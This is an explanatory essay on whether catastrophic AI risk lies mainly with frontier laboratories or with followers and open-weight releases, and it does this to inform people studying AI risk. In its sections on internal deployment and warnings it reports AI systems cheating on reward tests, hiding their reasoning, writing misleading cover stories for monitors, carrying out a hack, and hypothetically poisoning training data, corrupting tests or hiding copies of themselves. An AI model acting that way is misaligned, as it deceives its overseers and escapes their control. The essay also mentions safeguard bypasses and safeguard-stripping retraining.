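# Whether catastrophic AI risk lies mainly with the leading laboratories or with those who follow them

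## Leaders, followers and the kinds of catastrophe in dispute

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI systems on clusters of specialised chips that few others can afford. Some are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some of their own executives warn that the attempt could end in catastrophe. Other developers in China, Europe and the United States reach the same abilities somewhat later and at lower cost, and several publish their models for anyone to download. People who take the risk of catastrophe seriously disagree about which group to worry about more.

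On the leader view, the danger lies with whoever pushes capabilities furthest, because nobody can lose control of a superintelligence before somebody builds one, and the leading companies will probably be the first to try. On the follower view, the developers behind them add the greater danger, because they spread powerful abilities without the safeguards (trained refusals, monitoring, user bans) that keep people from doing harm with a model. Which view is right affects whom a prohibition should restrain. Three companies under one government might account for most of the problem if the leader view is right, while on the follower view the list includes developers on several continents and possibly everyone who has downloaded a model.

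### Who leads, who follows and who publishes

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including any that a laboratory uses only internally. A leader is a developer whose systems define the frontier. A fast follower reaches a leader's level of capability within months of the leader, whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that are set in training and determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests.

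*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" because developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training data and full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can cheaply retrain it on new data and remove its safeguards in the process. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

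"Leader" and "follower" describe how close a developer stands to the frontier, while "open-weight" and "closed" describe how outsiders get at a model. Public argument tends to fuse the two, so that "follower" comes to mean a Chinese company giving its models away. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, does fit that picture. Elon Musk's xAI does not, since it is American and sells its current Grok models closed. Amazon (2026) is American too, and it published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Ergo also shows fairly well what following looks like in numbers. On a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, the company gave Ergo 65.4 points out of 100, against 85.3 for the best current closed model in the comparison and 55.3 for GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation. (Amazon ran the test itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

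An open release can be far from the frontier. The chipmaker Nvidia offers Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which turns recorded phone calls into text on a single chip and has no bearing on catastrophic risk. Leaders also release weaker models. Google publishes the Gemma series, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 while keeping its stronger systems closed.

As of early December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and about a week later OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On November 18, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third behind those two (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), and Google reports the same rank in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The followers include the developers of open-weight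 models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on December 3 and Ergo the strongest American one, both some months behind Claude Fable 5.2. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in early November (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). xAI, with Grok 4.7, and Meta, with Muse Wonder, are also followers.

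The lead can pass from one company to another within weeks. Three weeks before Neon came third, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had ranked another Google model, Carbon, first. In the same October ranking, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Carbon on a test of office work that a model carries out over many steps. A developer can therefore trail overall and still lead in one skill, which would matter a good deal if the skill were dangerous.

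Rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic announced new results in lattice cryptography (encryption that should withstand quantum computers) and said it had found them with unreleased Claude models, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Raschka likewise cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in his figures earlier with private models. The true frontier is therefore somewhat ahead of the published one, but outsiders do not know by how much.

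### Three catastrophes under one word

The term "AI risk" covers several outcomes, each caused by a different kind of actor. In a loss of control, an AI system causes a catastrophe by acting against its operators' intentions when nobody can stop it. In misuse, people cause a catastrophe by using an AI system to do harm, for instance to shut down a power grid or make a pathogen. In permanent dominance, one government uses AI to gain a hold over everyone else that nobody can later break. In the last two cases, the system may work exactly as its users wish.

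*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties loss of control and misuse to different causes. Loss of control depends on how carefully a developer trains its model, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether anyone will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Misuse depends on the safeguards around the model. A laboratory might therefore have excellent filters against would-be bioterrorists and still train a system that deceives its own engineers, while a perfectly obedient model could help a terrorist if its developer published the weights.

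Dominance gets less discussion. Amodei raises a related concern when he rejects a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But the definition isn't limited to authoritarian states, so a democracy with an unbreakable lead would also be a worry. A government can use its superintelligence to dominate others only if it can control it, so people who fear dominance are assuming that at least the winner can solve the control problem.

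People who think the risk lies mainly with the leading laboratories worry mainly about loss of control. They also tend to blame the leaders for part of what followers do. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing to superintelligence, however carefully, Anthropic induces others to race there too.

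People who hold the follower view think first of misuse, because one successful attack is enough and each new developer or open release gives attackers another opportunity. Their view can also cover loss of control, since a careless follower could build an uncontrollable system some time after a careful leader had avoided doing so. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, as when someone downloads a very capable model, removes its safeguards, orders it to spread across the internet and then cannot call it back. Dominance comes up mostly as a reason for the leaders not to stop, so it usually appears on the follower side of the argument.

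People's stated arguments are not a reliable guide to their fears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner reports that many people who publicly call for restricting the spread of AI because of terrorists turn out to worry at least as much about AI takeover when she presses them a little. She suspects that they lead with hackers and bioterrorists because those threats sound more respectable.

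### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's essay also draws a distinction that is important to this dispute. A policy with a frontier target aims at the most advanced systems of the day. Export controls on chips, for example, can reduce the number of actors able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may require, though they cannot keep someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims at a set level of ability, whoever has it. An example would be an attempt to deny everyone a model that can help a novice hack the US power grid.

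The difference matters because the two costs move in opposite directions. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, so the companies that can do it stay few and easy to find. Matching a level that somebody has already reached keeps getting cheaper. Toner says that it is often only a couple of years from the point when a task needs a world-class computing cluster to the point when it runs on a gaming chip in a laptop. (That does not hold for every open model on its release day. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the "3T" class, which presumably means about three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer.)

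Toner illustrates the trouble with uranium. If the quantity and enrichment needed for a bomb kept falling every year, inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that permanent restriction is the wrong answer to misuse. She would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period in which defenders can prepare before a known dangerous capability becomes widely available. They might stockpile protective equipment or overhaul the security of power companies. She does favour delaying open releases for a while, because the delay lengthens the buffer.

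She says explicitly that her argument does not extend to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new weapons, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

Superintelligence fits awkwardly into the distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets. Until somebody builds it, only the leaders are close, so a policy against it can target the frontier. But superintelligence is also a level of ability. If the cost of reaching it falls as it has for other levels, the same policy will gradually become a fixed-capability policy, and more and more developers will have to comply. A holder of the leader view can reply that if the first uncontrollable system is catastrophic, there may be no later period to plan for. That is a fair reply if the leaders go ahead, but a much weaker one if they refrain and the followers keep working towards superintelligence.

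Amodei's proposed legislation targets both the leading companies and fixed levels of capability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, and regulators could block any model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. The thresholds are fixed, but which companies count as frontier depends on who is ahead, so a company behind the leaders could pass a threshold without the law covering it.

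### What a taboo would forbid

A taboo is a shared prohibition so strong that people consider breaking it disgraceful rather than merely disadvantageous. The standard example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons. If the only deterrent is a fine or a sanction, an actor who is rich or desperate enough may accept the penalty and go ahead. Where a taboo holds, officials and engineers mostly do not weigh the benefits of the act against the penalties, and a colleague who proposes it loses standing.

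A taboo against uncontrollable superintelligence would forbid creating a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and that its operators cannot reliably correct or shut down. It would not cover current models, even those that can help a hacker, or a superintelligence that stayed under control. Hardly anyone sets out to build a machine they know they cannot control, so a taboo covering only that case would restrain almost nobody. To have any effect, it would have to forbid the attempt until the builder had good evidence of control, and somebody would have to judge that evidence before the system existed.

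Company statements come close to a taboo but fall short of one. In *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*, Vishal Mathur (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as saying it would rather never build a superintelligence than build one that "realigns control". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Each is a company's promise about its own conduct, judged by the company itself, whereas a taboo depends on condemnation by others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is at least a joint undertaking, and the president called it "morally binding". But Mathur describes a single voluntary page that asks for internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are procedures, rather than forbidding an act as a taboo would.

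A claim about where the risk lies also needs to specify whether it concerns building, releasing or using a system. Building a system means training it. Releasing it means giving outsiders access, whether through the developer's servers or by publishing the weights. Using it means setting it to work, which a laboratory's own staff can do without any release. A developer can release the same model in very different ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable is available to all users, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that apply for access and pass verification.

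Loss of control could happen without a release, because a system could escape its operators during training or while engineers were using it inside the company. This is why Amodei wants companies to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and not just at launch. A ban on open releases would not affect a laboratory that kept its strongest system to itself.

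Misuse by outsiders, in contrast, usually begins with a release, though it could also begin with theft of the weights. A developer can withdraw a closed model or ban a user, but as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall published weights. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has to take precautions while building the model. Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's claim that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The weights appeared in early November on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and from then on Moonshot could not control how anyone used them.

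## The case that the main danger lies with whoever is furthest ahead

The best-known statement of the leader view is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. It argues that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques (quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped). In *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

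MIRI's claim is about "anyone" who builds the system, so taken literally it doesn't single out the leaders. MIRI expects the same outcome whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. The claim is a reason to worry about the leaders only if they are also likely to build the system first.

In the summer of 2026 more than a hundred companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and some supporters suspected that people who fear superintelligence were behind the opposition. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that he is neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, and he expects criminals to use them. But he would save his political effort for superintelligence, because he thinks people will have time to react to the criminals and not to a takeover.

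### The first system that nobody can stop

The leader view assumes that a superintelligence has to exist before anyone can lose control of it, that the leaders will probably build it first, and that a single failure is enough for catastrophe because people could not stop the system afterwards. If all three assumptions hold, the catastrophe will most likely start in the laboratory that is furthest ahead.

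The third premise needs the most support. At a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, doing about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI admits that physical experiments would slow them down, but thinks careful planning and very small, fast machinery would avoid much of the delay. It also expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to see a second one with different goals as a threat, and to remove its rivals if it easily could. The followers would then have no chance to build their own.

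Alexander explains in a footnote why people who only download a model are unlikely to be first. In 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them act as a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on training with enormous computing power, and people who have a model's open weights today "can use it but not improve upon it". "Improve" must mean making the model more capable in general, since these people can still remove its safeguards.

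That point covers downloaders, but not follower companies such as Moonshot, which train large models of their own, or a government with both big data centres and a stolen model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) considers the case of such a government, and argues that to move from fast follower to the front, a country would have to steal a leader's internal model soon after training, because the leader would have moved on by the time the public version could be stolen. In that case, the dangerous system would still have come from a leader's laboratory.

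### Why care does not make a leader safe

Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander argue that care helps only those who know what to do, and that nobody currently knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They are answering people who trust the leaders more than the followers, usually because the leaders seem more careful.

MIRI's argument starts with how AI systems are made. Engineers write a learning algorithm and choose the data, and the algorithm sets the model's parameters. Nobody can determine the system's goals by inspecting those parameters. Training works on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer because it connects certain acts with the whip, but doesn't care whether the trainer lives.

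Engineers normally deal with this sort of problem by trial and error, but here the trials may mislead them, since a system might behave well because it has no chance of taking over. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. The decisive test, which MIRI calls the "first critical try", comes when the system has a real opportunity to take over, and a failure then may be final. The reviewer Steven Adler notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. He writes that the problem is that aligning a superintelligence might be "one-strike-and-you're-out".

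Recent reporting fits the premise that the leading laboratories lack a method for controlling their most advanced models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who told her that researchers had found no technical solution. Part of the difficulty is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, Anthropic's spokesperson told her on the record that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

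### Abilities that nobody forecast

A leader is also the first to find out what a more capable model can do. OpenAI published unusually concrete evidence of this in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist proposed log-perplexity as a common measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). To calculate it, OpenAI gives a model text that was not in its training data, records the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score means better prediction.

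Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason productively step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and after it upgraded to a model scoring about 0.76, they began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

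Yudkowsky commented on the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A follower that reaches 0.76 some months later can at least look up which abilities OpenAI found at that score and test for them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against restricting open releases on speculative grounds, but accepts that the risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be novel.

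Perplexity is a rough measure. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Scores also depend on the data and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so a follower could not simply use OpenAI's list to predict what its own models will be able to do. The argument shows that the leader has less information than its followers, but not that they use theirs, and a follower that knows what to test for may not bother to test.

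### Systems that only employees use

A company's staff have often been using a model for weeks or months before it launches. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, the working use of a system only inside the organisation that developed it.

Internal systems often have weaker safeguards and wider access than public ones. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also read the company's private code, write code and start training runs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system with the wrong goals could poison its successor's training data or corrupt the tests meant to catch it, and how the damage might build up over several generations of models.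 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, warns that such a system could also hide copies of itself or alter training pipelines, and that people might eventually be unable to intervene.

People who think the main danger lies with the leaders worry most about the use of AI in AI research. If AI can improve the methods for making AI systems, each generation can help build the next one faster, and MIRI thinks this loop could quickly run out of control. There are early signs of the loop at OpenAI, where AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, according to Free Press Journal, and scores improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of that improvement to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part to automation, so the loop does not yet seem to be driving progress. Pachocki expects that to change. Simple ideas in his field have often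 gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". He also expects AI to help with safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

A company whose model speeds up research has a reason not to sell it to its rivals. AI Frontiers predicted in 2025 that the gap between internal and public models could therefore widen, and called the unreleased models the "hidden frontier". Later evidence is mixed. Delaney and colleagues found in April 2026 that companies were keeping new models internal for less time. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for about six months, whereas contractors tested GPT-5 for three weeks, though Delaney and colleagues caution that OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5 may have lasted longer. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. By November, however, Mills was reporting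 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Some people at the companies wanted to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them.

The most advanced models are hard to supervise from outside when companies keep them internal. Kwon and Casper observe that these models don't attract the user complaints, academic tests and press attention that public ones do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site. California's law on frontier AI does cover internal use, but it applies some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" without defining the word, and no independent body checks what companies report. A federal bill that they examined would allow enforcement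 only once a company released a system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly concludes that policymakers know too little about internal use to measure its risks, let alone govern them.

Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it directly, and AI Frontiers suggests giving cyber defenders early access so that the internal period provides time to adapt. But keeping it internal does nothing about loss of control, as Anthropic's spokesperson more or less conceded to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

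### Who gives a warning

Alexander thinks open weights add only a limited risk of takeover, whether or not the big companies align their systems. If the companies fail, open-weight models aren't ruining a situation that anyone had under control. If they succeed and an open model later proves dangerous, their aligned systems will have had about six months, by his estimate of the gap, to warn people and prepare.

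He finds misuse of open models more troubling, but he expects governments to deal with it after the first serious incident. He says people refuse to prepare for a disaster and then react strongly, often too strongly, once a small part of it has happened, as with the September 11 attacks, COVID and this year's hack of Hugging Face. So he asks of each danger whether waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks it would not be too late for hacking, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then ban open weights in a panic.

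Bioterrorism is a harder case for his argument. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody, and he reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a couple of deaths would alert people in time. He acknowledges that this could fail because such attacks are rare and AI moves fast, so there might be no attempt between the small improvement and the enormous one. He thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention anyway, though this is a guess about politics as much as about AI.

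He thinks waiting fails in the case of a superintelligence with hostile aims. Like Japan before Pearl Harbor, it would avoid alarming its victims until it was ready, but it would be better at judging when it was ready. MIRI likewise expects it to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively.

One difficulty for this argument is that the leaders' systems have shown warning signs. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, which became widely known. MIRI replies that the first systems to attempt a dangerous kind of behaviour are bad at it, so people catch them and conclude too early that the behaviour is nothing to fear, while later systems get better at it. The people who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. If they are right, a year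 without incidents could mean either that the models had become safer or that they had become better at concealment.

### Do the leaders' safety efforts count?

People who fear the followers more argue that the leaders at least try to be safe. The leaders presumably spend more on safety than anyone else, and they have more to lose from a disaster.

MIRI considers the industry's work on aligning superintelligence minimal, and partly a pretense to avoid regulation. Its main example is OpenAI, which announced a team for the problem in July 2023 and admitted that it had no way to steer a system much smarter than people. Ten months later, after a wave of resignations, the company disbanded the team. Since then, OpenAI has told Mills that it adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic has said that it delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.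 Employees told her they still feared that executives would put profits first.

How much the effort is worth depends on how hard alignment is, and the book's critics have a good case on this point. A review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats an AI takeover as plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely. If alignment is difficult but achievable, a careful leader might succeed where a careless follower would fail, and much of the danger would then lie with the follower. If the pessimists are right, extra spending makes little difference and the order of arrival matters most. The case that the main danger lies with the leader is therefore weaker the more hopeful one is about alignment.

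### What a leader's success would leave undone

Even if a leader builds a superintelligence that stays under control, someone else could still build one that doesn't. MIRI itself makes a similar point, noting that a cautious project may halt voluntarily but cannot stop an incautious one from "storming ahead". It therefore wants a worldwide ban, which would bind followers as well.

Alexander relies on the leaders' head start. Their aligned systems would prepare for the dangerous follower, and he expects defence to have the advantage from then on. Much of his argument depends on that expectation, but he doesn't defend it in the essay. He also doesn't say what preparing would involve. It might mean securing the world's computers or preventing the follower from finishing its system. A company or government able to prevent everyone else from finishing their systems would raise the fear of permanent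 dominance.

His six months also start only when a leader has an aligned superintelligence. If the leaders stopped short of building one, as Amodei has suggested they might have to, their head start would shrink. A follower that overtook them would then face new abilities without precedent, use its strongest models in private and give no warning. This is consistent with the leader view, which concerns whoever is furthest ahead, not necessarily the companies that are ahead today.

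### How sudden the arrival would have to be

The case also assumes that superintelligence arrives abruptly enough for the first builder to decide the outcome. If it arrived gradually, several developers might have systems of similar strength, none able to overpower the rest, and people could learn from many smaller failures along the way. Lawfare says the book also leaves open what happens before the first superhuman system.

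MIRI expects AI to advance quickly partly because of its progress in games. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and a later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human after three days of learning from scratch. But a Go program can play itself as often as its computers allow, whereas AI research needs experiments, chips and electricity. OpenAI's mathematical results are perhaps better evidence, since a modest improvement in the score brought a sudden gain in ability. They show that a single skill can improve suddenly, but not that one company's system could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else.

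The first builder is decisive if its system becomes impossible to stop before a follower has a comparable one, which does not require an overnight explosion. With Alexander's six-month gap, the transition would have to take less than six months, which is fast but not absurd if AI is by then doing most of the research. If the transition were slower, followers would have comparable systems while the outcome was still open, and their conduct would matter as much as the leader's.

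## The case that followers and open releases add the greater danger

In the summer of 2026, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI summed up the follower view: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." SaferAI had just tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models by a few months and refused none of the hacking and biology tasks testers gave it. A weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one if the stronger one blocks most attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe drew the same contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos, the restricted Anthropic model that had alarmed governments that spring.

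Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, shares part of this view. In July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website on July 27, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, and described two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him more, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. In the other, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models themselves turn out to be badly aligned. Open weights are relevant only to this second scenario. Amodei thinks they may make it worse, because developers can hardly guard or monitor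 a published model and cannot withdraw it.

He doesn't think a ban on business use would help, since terrorists are unlikely to operate as legitimate American companies. He wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks it might, because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

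Others extend the view to loss of control. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes forecasts that leave out open models. It follows an earlier post arguing that nobody has a plan for preventing loss of control in open models. Most AI safety researchers the author questioned in 2024 were much less worried about open models than about the laboratories. They expected the laboratories to meet any danger first and warn everyone. The author replies that a laboratory might keep quiet, that researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning sign, and that some developers would go on publishing anyway.

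### More people with the same ability

A company that publishes a model has to worry about everyone with enough hardware to run it, not just its staff, its customers and thieves. The hardware need not be extensive. Saxe estimated that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 in private on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and that retraining it to accept any request would be trivial. Open releases also help governments such as North Korea's, which may never train a frontier model but has skilled hackers and can download whatever others publish.

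The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why it matters how many people can use a dangerous technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, so a civilisation that keeps drawing will eventually be ruined unless it takes extraordinary precautions. By "default" he means roughly the world as it is, where the police cannot reliably stop crimes in advance, no authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people would destroy everything if they could. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if most people in that world were decent, a few would soon destroy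 its cities.

Bostrom also considers technologies that cause a disaster by accident the first time someone tries them. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Superintelligence as MIRI describes it resembles that case, and the number of people with access hardly matters. An open model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus resembles the cheap bomb. So the hypothesis gives some support to either view, depending on which technology arrives first.

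The cheap-bomb case applies only if somebody wants the disaster. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, and the developer may have meant it as a stunt, but a more capable agent given the same instruction could do serious damage even if the developer wasn't serious.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years, responded to the LessWrong post on this point. Few groups want to build a supervirus, he wrote, and the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to do it for them. He would worry a lot more if someone could show him ten groups, for example, that wanted to build one and lacked only the know-how. Nobody in the exchange produced such a list, but terrorists who lack the means have little reason to advertise their intentions,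 so its absence is weak evidence that such groups are rare.

Downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to run thousands of copies of it, which limits what a small group can do. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, therefore treats access to computing power as a separate thing to control. This limit matters for a large automated hacking campaign but hardly matters for someone who needs clear instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors.

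### A release that nobody can take back

The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reports. xAI and Google can patch those closed models, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot patch the copies other people hold. Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, said in a talk in late 2025 that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate the use of open models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

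Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. Casper reports that the best safeguards added after a model's main training withstand a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data works about ten times better, though he calls this result a proof of concept.

Published models can also become more capable after their release. Meta published Llama 3 405B in July 2024, when no one outside the leading laboratories knew how to train a model to reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had shown that about a thousand worked examples could teach an existing model to reason this way, and anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could apply the method cheaply. This is a problem for Amodei's proposal, because a test before release measures only what the testers can get out of the model at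 the time. The developer of a closed model can retest it when a new method appears and restrict access if necessary.

Because a release is permanent, one developer's decision can undo the caution of all the others. Bostrom and his fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several people can each take some action alone, that the action would do more harm than good, and that each person judges its value independently, with some error. The action happens if even one of them errs far enough towards optimism. If each has a 10% chance of that error, the chance that somebody acts is one minus 0.9 to the power of the number of people, which is 27% for three people and 65% for ten. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes the mistake, even if nobody in it is reckless or malicious.

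Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that anyone who finds that everyone else has declined to act treat this as evidence against acting. Developers seem to take some account of the danger. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay is better than nothing, but two weeks is short when the release is permanent, and users can remove many of the safeguards afterwards.

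The curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten regulators could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the public would lose some models that do more good than harm.

### Each new builder has to succeed again

If a leading laboratory found a way to control its AI systems, later builders would not automatically control theirs. They may be able to copy the method if the leader publishes it and it is cheap enough to use, but a follower in a hurry may skip it.

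How much of the danger comes from followers depends on how hard superintelligence is to control. Suppose that ten developers build superintelligences one after another, that any failure is catastrophic, and that each has the same independent chance of failing. If that chance is 90%, as pessimists at MIRI might say, catastrophe is almost certain and the first builder accounts for most of the risk. If it is 10%, catastrophe is still 65% likely, but the first builder accounts for only 10 of those 65 percentage points. Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. If the developers all use similar methods, they will probably succeed or fail together, and the later builders add much less risk.

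The calculation also leaves out any protection from the first success, which Kokotajlo thinks would be large. In his picture, a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of an early-2027 frontier model in 2028, but by then "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. They would probably discover any terrorist group that tried to build a bioweapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they missed one. He said twice that he was not confident of this. He also thought that, in the version of his scenario without a slowdown, the leader would realistically launch first strikes on rivals that seemed a real threat, so the protection could itself be dangerous.

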